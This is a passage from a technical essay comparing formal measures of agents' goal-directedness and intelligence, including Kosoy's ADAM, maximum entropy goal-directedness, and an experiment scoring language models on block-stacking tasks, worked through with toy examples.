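The earlier definition needs more care because it measures the prior ζ by its divergence from a simplicity prior ζ₀, which also depends on the machine. Suppose ζ gives a probability of 2^(−1000) to an environment that is easy to tell from all others. If ζ₀ gives it 2^(−10), the environment contributes about 1 bit to the divergence. If a new machine raises ζ₀'s probability to 2^(−5), the contribution is about 31 bits, so a 5-bit change in the length of one description changes the penalty by about 30 bits. A different choice of ζ can compensate, but Kosoy states the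 claim only briefly and doesn't show that a suitable ζ always exists.

Changing the machine can reverse a close ranking even when a genuine constant limits how far each score moves, because the scores can move by different amounts. In the room with ten signals, the constant process led the follower by 6 bits to 4, with invented lengths of 4 bits for Zeros and 6 for Comfort. On a machine that needs 7 bits for Zeros and 3 for Comfort, the follower leads by 7 to 3, although neither length changed by more than 3 bits. If each score can change by at most d bits, only a lead of more than 2d bits is certain to survive a change of machine.

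*Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing between models, remarking that the invariance constant "does not make a choice from finite data canonical". *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) likewise warns that using another machine could change most of its model rankings, especially since its descriptions are only tens of bits long.

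### When the prior is fixed in advance

Kosoy's claim does not apply to the random-policy score g in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Definition 1.6), where ζ is fixed before the calculation. The following argument is an analysis of that definition, not a published result.

If U and ζ stay the same, changing the machine behind a simplicity baseline changes the probability of each set of policies by at most a constant factor, so g changes by at most a constant number of bits. Changing ζ is more of a problem because it can change which policies count as better than the candidate.

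To see this, suppose the heater in the room might be wired backwards, so that an answer of 0 turns it on. Comfort now counts how often the heater does the right thing. The candidate can't discover the wiring, because its answers don't affect the signals. If normal wiring takes 1 bit to describe and reversed wiring takes 2, a simplicity prior over these two possibilities gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. An output that matches k of the ten signals has an expected Comfort of

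2k/3 + (10 − k)/3 = (10 + k)/3

More matches are better, so the follower is the best of the 1,024 behaviours and scores 10 bits under a uniform baseline. If we swap the two lengths, the expected Comfort becomes (20 − k)/3. Fewer matches are then better, so the follower is the worst behaviour and scores 0 bits.

In the version with random signals, the same swap reduces the follower's score from 2,046 bits to 0, and a longer sequence would make the drop larger. The lengths still change by only one bit each, so no constant bounds the effect for all candidates.

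Kosoy and Appel's worst-case rule doesn't help the follower either. If the set ζ contains both the certainty that the wiring is normal and the certainty that it is reversed, an output that matches k signals is worth the smaller of k and 10 − k. The follower's output is worth 0, so it scores 0 bits. The constant process matches exactly five signals, which puts it among the 252 best behaviours and gives it a score of 2 bits.

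For a candidate inside a known world program, ζ could put all its weight on that program. ζ would then not depend on the choice of machine, but the candidate would be judged by facts it may not know. Suppose a tenant's landlord wrongly tells her that the heater is wired backwards, so she does the opposite of the correct response to each signal. She would score 0 bits on Comfort, although she is trying to stay comfortable and acting sensibly on what she believes. A measure that infers the prior along with the goal could give her credit for this, after subtracting the bits needed to describe her mistaken belief.

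## How much does the score depend on the reference policy?

A score that measures how rarely a policy drawn from a baseline matches the candidate depends on which policies the baseline contains and how likely each one is. There are four obvious baselines, and the score means something different with each.

With a uniform baseline, the score measures how small a target the candidate hit, and the target's size depends on what counts as one behaviour. Suppose the heater in the room with ten signals has two switches and runs only when both are on. If we count settings of the switches, the follower's score on Comfort rises from 10 bits to 12.08, even though the heater behaves as before. The constant process's score on Zeros falls from 10 bits to 4.15, because three of the four settings leave the heater off. A commenter on Demski's essay *Meaning and Agency* (2023) makes the same point about a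 child who struggles to pick something up. An adult who had to choose every joint angle, or the timing of every nerve signal, would probably do worse than the child.

With a simplicity baseline, the score measures how far the candidate's success exceeds what short programs usually achieve.

The third baseline is the world as it would run without the candidate, which is the default distribution in Yudkowsky's optimization power. With this baseline, the score measures how much difference the candidate makes, so the same follower can get different scores depending on what else would control the heater. If nobody else would touch the heater, ten 0s are certain without the follower, and its score on Comfort is infinite. If an occupant would work the switch and get each signal right 90% of the time, all ten answers would be right 35% of the time without the follower, and it scores 1.5 bits. With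 a perfect backup thermostat in the room, it scores 0.

The last option is a null action, where the candidate stays in the world but does nothing. This can differ from removing it, since a night watchman may deter burglars even by sitting still. With a single reference policy, the chance that it does as well as the candidate is either 0 or 1. If "nothing" means always answering 0, which matches five signals on Comfort, the follower and the faulty follower both get infinite scores, and the arbitrary string gets 0 because it also matches five. We could use the gain in utility instead, which is 5 for the follower and 3 for the faulty one, but then the score depends again on the arbitrary units of utility. We also have to decide what counts as doing nothing. For a driver on a motorway, it might mean holding the wheel still or letting go of it.

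### The room with a simplicity baseline

To see how much a simplicity baseline changes the score, we give probability 1/8 to each of four short policies: always 0, always 1, copy the signal, and invert the signal. We spread the remaining 1/2 evenly over all 1,024 strings. The last two columns subtract the invented description lengths from earlier (4 bits for Zeros, 6 for Comfort and 12 for a Copy function).

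| Candidate and utility function | g, uniform | g, simplicity | g − K(U), uniform | g − K(U), simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower on Comfort | 10 | 2.99 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Faulty follower on Comfort | 4.19 | 2.71 | −1.8 | −3.3 |
| Constant process on Zeros | 10 | 2.99 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Arbitrary string on its Copy function | 10 | 11 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The follower drops to 2.99 bits because one random policy in eight now copies the signal. The constant process drops by the same amount for the same reason. A very short program can match the behavior of a rock that stays where it is or a thermostat that tracks the temperature, so neither the rock nor the thermostat scores high.

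The arbitrary string's score rises by one bit, because only half the probability now goes to strings in general. A simplicity baseline makes complicated behaviour rare, so arbitrary behaviour scores highly unless we subtract a penalty for the complexity of the utility function. We have to measure that complexity in a language comparable to the baseline's. The string has a probability of 2^(−11) in this baseline, and a Copy function has to contain the string, so its penalty should be about 11 bits or more. If the penalty were only 5 bits, the arbitrary string would score higher than every other candidate in the room.

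Subtracting the charge puts all four candidates below zero, with the follower behind the constant process and the arbitrary string. That order depends on the invented lengths, so I wouldn't read anything into it. But the negative scores make sense, because nothing in this room takes ingenuity. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the inferred utility function should be stable only for strongly agentic policies, and that there is no canonical way to ascribe one to a rock.

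The gap between good and perfect performance almost disappears. The faulty follower is now 0.28 bits behind the follower, compared with 5.8 bits under the uniform baseline. Random policies match at least eight signals 15.2% of the time, mostly by copying, which matches all ten. In the version with random signals, the thermostat that made one rare mistake lost 10 bits. If we give the same four policies probability 1/8 each there and spread the rest over all 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, that thermostat and the perfect follower both score 3.00 bits.

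This could be good or bad, depending on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether a process is a thermostat at all shouldn't care much about two wrong answers, but someone comparing two thermostats would want the 5.8 bits.

The result also depends on which policies count as simple. If we replace "copy the signal" on the list with "alternate 0 and 1", the follower's score on Comfort jumps to 11 bits. Changing the language can cause such a replacement, because copying is a short program only if the language has a short way to refer to the signal.

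### Taking the agent out of the world

The no-candidate baseline raises a different problem. Yudkowsky illustrates intelligence with the example of a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will reach the airport even though he can't predict any of the turns. To score the friend, we would compare their arrival with where the car would end up if it turned at random at each junction.

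Demski objects that this baseline doesn't represent Yudkowsky's actual beliefs. If we sampled from those beliefs, the car would take different turns but always reach the airport in good time, because Yudkowsky believes that the friend knows the way. To get a car that wanders, we have to remove the friend's competence from his model of the world and leave everything else unchanged. Demski suspects that any algorithm for this would include an "agency detector", since we have to identify the agent before we can remove its competence. The measure would then be a sanity check on agents we have already found, not a way to find them.

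A commenter replies that people do this all the time and get meaningful answers. Sometimes they have nothing to forget, as when a walker climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses. She knows at once that something has been optimizing, and her baseline is what she expected a moment ago. When the optimizer is familiar, such as a capable friend, we can imagine what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski agrees that people can do this but doubts that there is a satisfying mathematical version, especially one that doesn't rely on another agent detector.

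The walker's case seems to escape the objection, but only the first time. When she climbs the hill again the next day, she expects the houses, so they score close to zero. Comparing the friend with a typical person gives a stable answer, but we can do that only after we have recognized the friend as a person.

The commenter also proposes comparing the whole system's actual trajectory with the average over every trajectory it could have taken. The agent's successes are part of this average, but they hardly affect it if most other trajectories do much worse. If most trajectories do equally well, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, the actual one doesn't stand out, which the commenter considers the right result. This baseline doesn't require deleting anything, but someone still has to decide how much weight each trajectory gets. The commenter concedes that it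 wouldn't help anyone look for a powerful optimizer inside a neural network.

The commenter credits the idea to Alex Flint, who studies optimization as a property of physical systems. Demski instead reads Flint as looking for states that a system keeps returning to after disturbances, without comparing an optimizer with anything. He thinks that approach suits a continuing goal, such as being president, better than a goal with a date, such as becoming president in 2030. His other reservation is that it relies on disturbances that may never happen.

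The random-policy score also avoids this problem, because it changes only the candidate's policy instead of deleting anything. We don't have to decide whether a program is an agent before scoring it, so we could score every program in the world, including rocks, and use the scores to sort them. We could also delete each region of the world in turn, but we would have to choose what replaces it. If we removed the thermostat, the heater might stay off, stay on or be controlled by the occupant, and as we saw, this choice can change the score from 0 to infinity.

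### An observer's honest beliefs as the baseline

Demski's own answer is to use the observer's real beliefs, with nothing removed. He starts with a relation he calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if, on learning that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give it the same probability:

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

If Bob has looked at a coin and Alice hasn't, she adopts his belief about how it landed. Similarly, Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing U when she would copy his choice if she learned it and wanted to maximize U herself.

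Suppose Alice can't see the signals in the room, thinks each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and believes the faulty follower is right four times out of five. If she wanted to maximize Comfort, she would copy its answers, so the follower counts as an agent with that goal. If she could see the signals, she would overrule its third and eighth answers, so it would no longer count as one.

One commenter takes this to mean that Alice can only recognize agents at least as strong as herself. Another points out that children are clearly agents, even though he is more competent than they are at everything. Demski replies that children surprise him often enough to qualify. For agents that don't, he would judge from the perspective of an observer with less time, memory or data. This is a reasonable repair, but someone still has to decide how weak the observer should be, which brings back the choice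 of baseline. For example, an Alice who can't see the room will copy any process that she thinks is right more than half the time.

Endorsement also gives a yes or no instead of a number. Demski hoped to get degrees of endorsement by comparing pairs. If Alice would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but wouldn't follow Bob after hearing Carol's, she trusts Carol more. He expected these comparisons to form a consistent order but hadn't checked, and a commenter found a counterexample.

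Alice has to guess a hidden coin toss. Yann looks at the coin and misreports it a quarter of the time, while Zoe misreports it one time in a hundred. Xavier says only whether Zoe was wrong. Alice follows Yann over Xavier, since Xavier alone tells her nothing about the coin, and she follows Zoe over Yann. But she won't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because when Xavier says Zoe was wrong, Alice guesses the opposite of Zoe's report. Demski wondered whether another definition would avoid this. As currently defined, endorsement can't replace a score for ranking many candidates.

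### When a short program does the searching

A simplicity baseline also has a drawback, because it limits the score of any candidate whose policy a short program could find by brute-force search, such as the perfect chess player described earlier.

Suppose the goal is to open a safe whose 40-bit code is the only solution to a puzzle. Stating the puzzle takes 15 bits, and instructions for trying every code take 5 more, so a 20-bit program can open the safe. If we score a candidate by the length of the shortest equally good program, minus the 15 bits that state the puzzle, a candidate that opens the safe gets at most 20 − 15 = 5 bits. The limit would still be 5 bits if the code were 40,000 bits long and the puzzle were equally short.

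Kosoy's ADAM measure avoids the exact form of this problem by using priors that no program can compute, but a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that a version of it returns. A program can approximate the ideal agent for some goal U, with a setting n that controls how good the approximation is. Its description contains h bits of general instructions, the goal and n. If n is a value A(k, k) of the Ackermann function, describing it takes only about log₂ k bits, even though the function grows so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits.

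- If the best-fitting goal is at least K(U) − h bits long, subtracting its length from the program's leaves at most about 2h + log₂ k.
- If the best-fitting goal is shorter than that, we can aim the same program at it directly. Assuming this does at least as well on that goal, the score is at most about h + log₂ k.

If h is 1,000 bits and k is a million, the agent scores no more than about 2,020 bits, however capable it is. The commenter calls the argument heuristic because the assumption in the second case can fail for some goals. Kosoy replied that she already knew about the problem, which is why she expects ADAM in its present form to be only a toy model. She thinks a realistic version would have to count computation as well as description length.

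### Putting a price on time and memory

Her earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence already did this, through the complexity measure C. A short program runs once and builds a circuit, which then computes the policy's answers step by step. The complexity is

C = L + a log₂ T + bS + c log₂ T₀ + dS₀

where

- L is the length of the program;
- T is the size of the circuit;
- S is the circuit's depth or the number of bits the policy remembers between steps, whichever is larger;
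- T₀ and S₀ are the time and memory the program needs to build the circuit.

Kosoy compares building the circuit to training a neural network, and running the circuit to using the trained network. The coefficients a, b, c and d set how many bits each term adds, and any of them can be zero. Because of the logarithms, a search through all n-bit strings adds only about n bits.

To rescore the safe, suppose we count only program length and the time spent building the circuit, with a weight c on the time. If checking one code takes negligible time, the search totals 20 + 40c bits. A program that contains the code itself would instead total, say, 42 bits.

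| Price of building time (c) | Search | Writing out the code | Cheapest minus the goal's 15 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 42 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 42 | 9 |
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 27 |

The short length of the search program no longer limits the score to 5 bits, but at a price of 1, a search through 2^m possibilities still adds at most m bits. Even an astronomically long search therefore adds only hundreds of bits. The score also doesn't depend on how a candidate got its answer. Someone who was told the code gets the same 27 bits as someone who worked it out, because the score is defined on policies, not on the programs that produce them.

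Kosoy claims that raising the penalties on computation can lower a policy's score by at most a constant. Informally, an agent that is very smart when computation is lightly penalized is still very smart when it is heavily penalized. She also thinks a policy with an infinite score under low penalties still has an infinite score under higher ones. The safe example is consistent with the main claim, since its score only rises as the penalties increase.

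She doesn't prove this, and it isn't obvious, because putting more weight on computation time also makes the goal more complex. Suppose checking a single code takes 2⁴⁰ steps and the whole search takes 2⁸⁰. At a weight of 0.1, the goal takes 19 bits and the search 28, a difference of 9 bits. At a weight of 1, the simplest policy writes out the code, which takes 42 bits. The simplest statement of the goal now also contains the code and takes about 43 bits, so nothing is left. With longer codes and correspondingly slower checks, the drop gets bigger. The claim can hold only if some other goal accounts for the policy in fewer bits.

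If only one resource has a price, Kosoy suggests also measuring a policy's intelligence by the lowest price at which its score becomes infinite. She compares this to a phase transition in physics. Her prior over environments gives each program a probability proportional to 2^(−C), just as the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution makes states exponentially less probable as their energy rises. The prices correspond to quantities like temperature.

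Penalizing programs for the computation they use doesn't by itself make any of this practical. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that earlier attempts to limit the resources of programs in a simplicity prior, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, typically lead to agents that a computer could run in principle but not in a reasonable time.

### Are goal-directed policies simple or complex?

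Kosoy's definition requires a goal-directed policy to be much more complex than its goal. In another argument, simplicity is the sign of a goal. That argument starts from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's comparison of two programs that play noughts and crosses equally well. One searches ahead through the possible moves, and the other looks up each position in a table. If the winning condition changes, only the program that searches can still win.

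According to the argument, the two programs also differ in length. A typical table needs a separate entry for every observation, so its description is about as long as the list of observations. Given the map, a policy for leaving a maze has a much shorter description, which is to reward the exit, put the same small penalty on every other square and run a standard learning algorithm. This description stays the same length however large the maze is. If every square has its own arbitrary reward, the description is again as long as a table's, and there is no goal we could state briefly.

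A critic answered that an agent that always does A is extremely simple but has no goal. The argument's author agreed, because such an agent does nothing to ensure it can still do A if something goes wrong. So simplicity is at most a necessary condition for having a goal.

Another commenter asked how complex a program is if, like AlphaZero, it learned chess by playing against itself. In a made-up example, the code that recognizes checkmate takes 100 bytes, the training code 50,000, and the trained network a billion. The program's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because the definition allows a program to spend a year training the network before making its first move. The commenter had been thinking of the billion-byte network that chooses the moves.

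We can also see from these numbers why the two positions are mostly compatible. The chess policy is simple compared with a table of answers for every position, which distinguishes it from an arbitrary table. But it is complex compared with the rule for checkmate, which distinguishes it from a rock.

| Policy | Compared with a full table of answers | Compared with its simplest goal |
|---|---|---|
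| Always 0 | Much simpler | About as complex |
| Copy the signal | Much simpler | About as complex |
| Arbitrary table | About as complex | About as complex |
| Strong chess play | Much simpler | Much more complex |

With plain Kolmogorov complexity and a computable prior, the case in the last row can't occur, because the brute-force description of the best policy is too short. In the argument from simplicity, this short description is a sign of a goal, but for Kosoy it is the reason to penalize computation.

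Complexity alone is not a sign of agency on either view. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a series of coin tosses will almost always produce a string with no short description, but Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies will rarely score high on ADAM. A short program without random input can't produce a high-scoring policy either, because a policy's ADAM score never exceeds its description length by more than a constant.

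The two positions do conflict over policies with irrelevant quirks. A chess player might always win, but choose among equally good winning moves by consulting an enormous arbitrary list. Her policy has a very long description, so by the argument from simplicity she looks less goal-directed than a player without the list. Kosoy's definition gives both players the same score for winning, just as it gave the million-line heater program no credit for its extra length. Kosoy's answer seems better here, since the list doesn't affect how well the player pursues the win.

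## What have experiments with such scores found?

Nobody can compute Kosoy's measures or universal intelligence exactly, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Experimenters therefore replace the incomputable part with a short list of goals, a sample of environments or a trained classifier. They also decide in advance which part of the system is the agent, what it observes and which actions it can take. The experiments therefore test how well the scores work on a known candidate, but not whether the scores could find one.

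### Language models that stack blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the goal-directedness of a language model as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model that chooses at random gets 0, and a model that does as well as its abilities allow gets 1, even if it doesn't solve the task perfectly.

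The models work in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, they must build the tallest tower they can from two blocks. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair makes 16.25 cm. Suppose a model can measure well enough to reach 16.1 cm on average but only reaches 15.8 cm. It beats a random pair by 0.8 cm when it could have beaten it by 1.1 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.73.

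There are four tasks:

- *Information Gathering* is the two-block tower. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- *Cognitive Effort* gives the heights and asks for a division of the blocks into two towers, with the lower tower as high as possible.
- *Plan and Execute* also requires the model to build these towers. A fifth of its actions are replaced by random ones, and a fifth of the status messages include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
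- The *Combined* task withholds the heights again, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test each required skill separately. For the two-block tower, they ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts in which an agent that makes errors of that size picks the two blocks that seem tallest. For the other tasks, they also test how many arrangements the model can list, how accurately it evaluates them, whether it picks the best one and whether it can build a given arrangement.

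Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were run 30 times on each task and skill. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was within the margin of error.

The main problem was measurement. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then started building without taking them. Averaging nine readings of a 9 cm block, instead of relying on one, reduces the standard error from 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm, so the extra readings would have helped.

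Long conversations can also make language models less accurate. To check whether this explained the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the skills one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so the conversation's length didn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

This study mainly varied the environment, one of the three choices behind a score. The order of the models by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. It was also similar on two other tests, except that some Gemini models were out of place. One test counted how many readings a model took of a single block, and the other measured how far it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Raw performance gave a different order. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building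 a given arrangement but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered their goal-directedness.

This is decent evidence that the score measures something other than skill, but all four tasks use the same blocks and require several of the same skills. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing a general trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. The models tested were from early 2025 or before. The study left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies.

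The baseline was always random action and the goal the one in the prompt. Adding "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But a model may have learned in training to finish quickly or keep its answers short. Measuring each block only once could then be a sensible compromise between two goals, yet it would still lower the model's goal-directedness score.

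In the room with ten signals, the goal-directedness score depends heavily on the ability test. The faulty follower matches eight signals, and random answers match five on average. If the follower can match all ten when tested on one signal at a time, its goal-directedness on Comfort is 3/5. If it misreads the same two signals in the test, its goal-directedness is 1.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

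The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, doesn't need an ability test. It asks how much better we can predict a policy π by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it acts at random:

MEG = max over m of the average, under π, of Σ [log m(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

The sum runs over the policy's decisions, and m(action) is the probability that a model m assigns to the action taken. The models are the most random policies for each attainable level of expected utility. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and predicts the mouse 0.28 bits better than a coin toss does. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit.

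In the room, the most random policy with a given expected Comfort matches each signal independently with the same probability, so we can calculate MEG by hand and compare it with the random-policy score g under a uniform baseline. The table also includes a process that matches two signals and one that inverts every signal.

| Candidate | Matches | MEG on Comfort (bits) | g on Comfort (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
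| Follower | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty follower | 8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Constant process | 5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two matches | 2 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Inverter | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For candidates that match at least half the signals, a standard bound on coin tosses shows that g is never lower than MEG, and the difference matters less in longer runs. The thermostat that matched 800 of 1,000 signals had a g of about 283 bits and a MEG of 278 bits. If random answers are the default, MEG also equals Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure for these candidates.

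When U is known, the algorithm finds the best model by searching over a single number, the "rationality parameter" β. A β of 0 gives random behaviour, and larger values give policies that favour high-utility actions more strongly. The algorithm computes the policy for some β and compares its expected utility with the candidate's. It raises β if the candidate's is higher and lowers β if the candidate's is lower, until the two match.

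When U is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck on a utility function that is not the best, so the result is only a lower bound.

### Optimizers and pessimizers

The inverter in the table gets the same MEG as the follower because β can be negative, and a negative β gives policies that favour low-utility actions. More generally, multiplying U by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves MEG unchanged.

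MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and getting every signal wrong is as unlikely as getting every signal right. A reader of the paper liked this property because they thought a superintelligent AI that promotes human values and one that does the exact opposite should both count as strongly goal-directed with respect to those values.

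That seems fine if the score only serves as a warning, but not if it is used to infer what someone wants. MEG can show that a mouse's behaviour depends strongly on where the cheese is, but it gives "wants cheese" and "wants to avoid cheese" the same score. The random-policy score distinguishes them, as would the signed version of MEG that MacDermott and colleagues mention, which is negative whenever a policy does worse than random.

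### Two objections to the measure

The same reader objected that MEG only compares a policy with others of equal competence. The reader is right about how the measure works. The definition includes models at every attainable level of utility, but the best model always has the same expected utility as the policy being scored, because the algorithm stops only when the two are equal.

MEG for a known goal therefore depends only on expected utility, though the paper doesn't derive this. In the decision problems that the algorithm covers, the average log-probability that a model gives to the candidate's actions is β times the candidate's expected utility, minus a term that doesn't depend on the candidate. Two policies with the same expected utility get the same score, even if they behave very differently. Above the random level, higher expected utility means higher MEG.

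This supports Everitt and colleagues, who complain that earlier measures, including this one, fail to separate goal-directedness from capability.

The second objection was to the proof that MEG is never negative. A model can predict a policy arbitrarily badly, so the proof might fail. One of the authors agreed that the original proof was wrong and replaced it. The new proof seems correct. Of all the policies that get the same utility as acting at random, acting at random is the most random, so the random policy is always one of the models. It predicts exactly as well as chance, which gives it a score of 0. MEG is the maximum score over all the models, so it can't be lower than 0.

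The reader also worried about accidental success, as when a rock happens to fit the neck of a bottle and seals it. One could rule this out by changing the size of the opening and seeing whether the rock adapts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG only measures behaviour in the situations that actually arise, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions lead them to different places.

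### Changing the goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, researchers made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four, and scored the best policy for each version. The scores are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

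| Squares in the goal | MEG on the actual reward | MEG on the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence of optimization, so the scores in the middle column mostly fall, apart from a small rise at the end. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and so fits the agent better. In the first row, the best utility function found scores lower than the actual reward, so the search probably got stuck.

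In another experiment, the agent took a random action some fraction of the time. With 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 on the actual reward and 26.1 on the best utility found. With 50%, it scored 0.2 and 2.9. Changing the goal hardly affected the order of the policies, but it changed their scores about tenfold. A mistake near a cliff loses a lot of reward, which may be why even a few mistakes reduced the score on the actual reward so much.

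MEG guards against Copy functions by letting the researcher restrict U to chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and leave out its actions. It doesn't subtract a penalty for complexity. Because a language model's actions are the text it writes, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed the model is towards that text wouldn't be very informative.

An earlier experiment shows that the set of permitted goals can also reverse a verdict. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons, then compared two explanations of its path. The "agent" explanation is that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The "device" explanation is that a lookup table determined each move from the triangle's last move and the type of square in front of it. The table below shows their results converted to bits. A lower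 number means the explanation predicts the path better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| To a balloon by a detour | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Turning at every wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
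| Random moves | 204 | 208 | Device |

The agent in the fifth row may switch goals. If it has to keep the same goal throughout, its number rises from 44 to 133 and the verdict changes to "device". This assumption moves the odds by 89 bits, far more than the difference between the straight path and the detour.

These numbers measure how sure we can be that something is an agent, not how strong an agent it is. The detour took 66 steps when the shortest route needed only 36, yet it gives 17 bits of evidence for an agent while the straight path gives 10, partly because a longer path provides more evidence. The last row shows another limitation, which is that the test compares only two explanations. Predicting each of the 100 random moves with a probability of 1/4 would take only 200 bits, fewer than either explanation needs.

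Orseau and colleagues note that the device explanation, which is the baseline here, can distort the comparison. For example, if devices are programs penalized for their running time but agents are not penalized for planning, almost everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on agents for the length of their goals.

### Changing the baseline

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy uniformly at random. The other picks a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. For example, if there are 1,000 possible policies and the second method picks a particular one 2% of the time, that policy's score is 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20.

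This gives a policy a higher score for being optimal for many reward functions, whereas a policy scores well under Kosoy's rule if it is hard to beat on one simple utility function. Xu and Rivera also want to favour simple goals, so they add a third method, which works like the second but gives a reward to only some of the states or transitions. They call these rewards sparse, and they call rewards given to every state or transition dense.

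Calculating the probabilities directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives the more goal-directed method a probability p, the score is p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

The first experiment used 10,000 small worlds, each with 10 states and four actions. The most useful clue for telling optimal policies from random ones was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies that were optimal for some reward function did this less often than random policies, and they tended to visit states from which they could reach many others. These clues were not enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. Optimal policies were also harder to distinguish from random ones in worlds with random transitions.

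The next test used Taxi, a simple game in which a driver picks up and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate their training policies, but the scores of other policies depended on the baseline. Ordinary Taxi players scored high when the baseline was random policies, but close to zero when the comparison was between sparse and dense rewards, even though Taxi gives its large reward only at the end of a trip.

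Xu and Rivera ran two further checks on trained Taxi policies. In one, they randomly replaced about half of the actions that made the taxi stay where it was, and the altered policies scored higher than the originals. In the other, they altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the score barely changed. If the classifiers were detecting the pursuit of a goal, this damage should have lowered the score. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive.

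Their last experiment used the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token of solutions to maths problems, and others on only one or ten random tokens per solution. A classifier trained to distinguish these copies by their internal activations also correctly ordered copies trained on a different set of maths problems. But training on one token doesn't give a model a distant goal to plan for. The classifier may only detect how much feedback a model received, so this is weak evidence about goal-directedness.

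### Changing the environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run. They generate programs at random, symbol by symbol, and run each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, which gives simple environments more weight without the need to calculate each environment's complexity. An agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

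Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they add an instruction for random numbers. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. A randomly set bit in each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so any agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, including one that acts at random and the chess player described earlier.

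They compared six agents. In the longest episodes, of 100,000 steps, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which picks every action at random.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), which learns from experience how valuable each action is after each observation.
4. Q(λ), a version of Q(0) that passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
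5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures.

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. With shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. An agent's rank can therefore depend on how long it has to learn, even when the environments stay the same.

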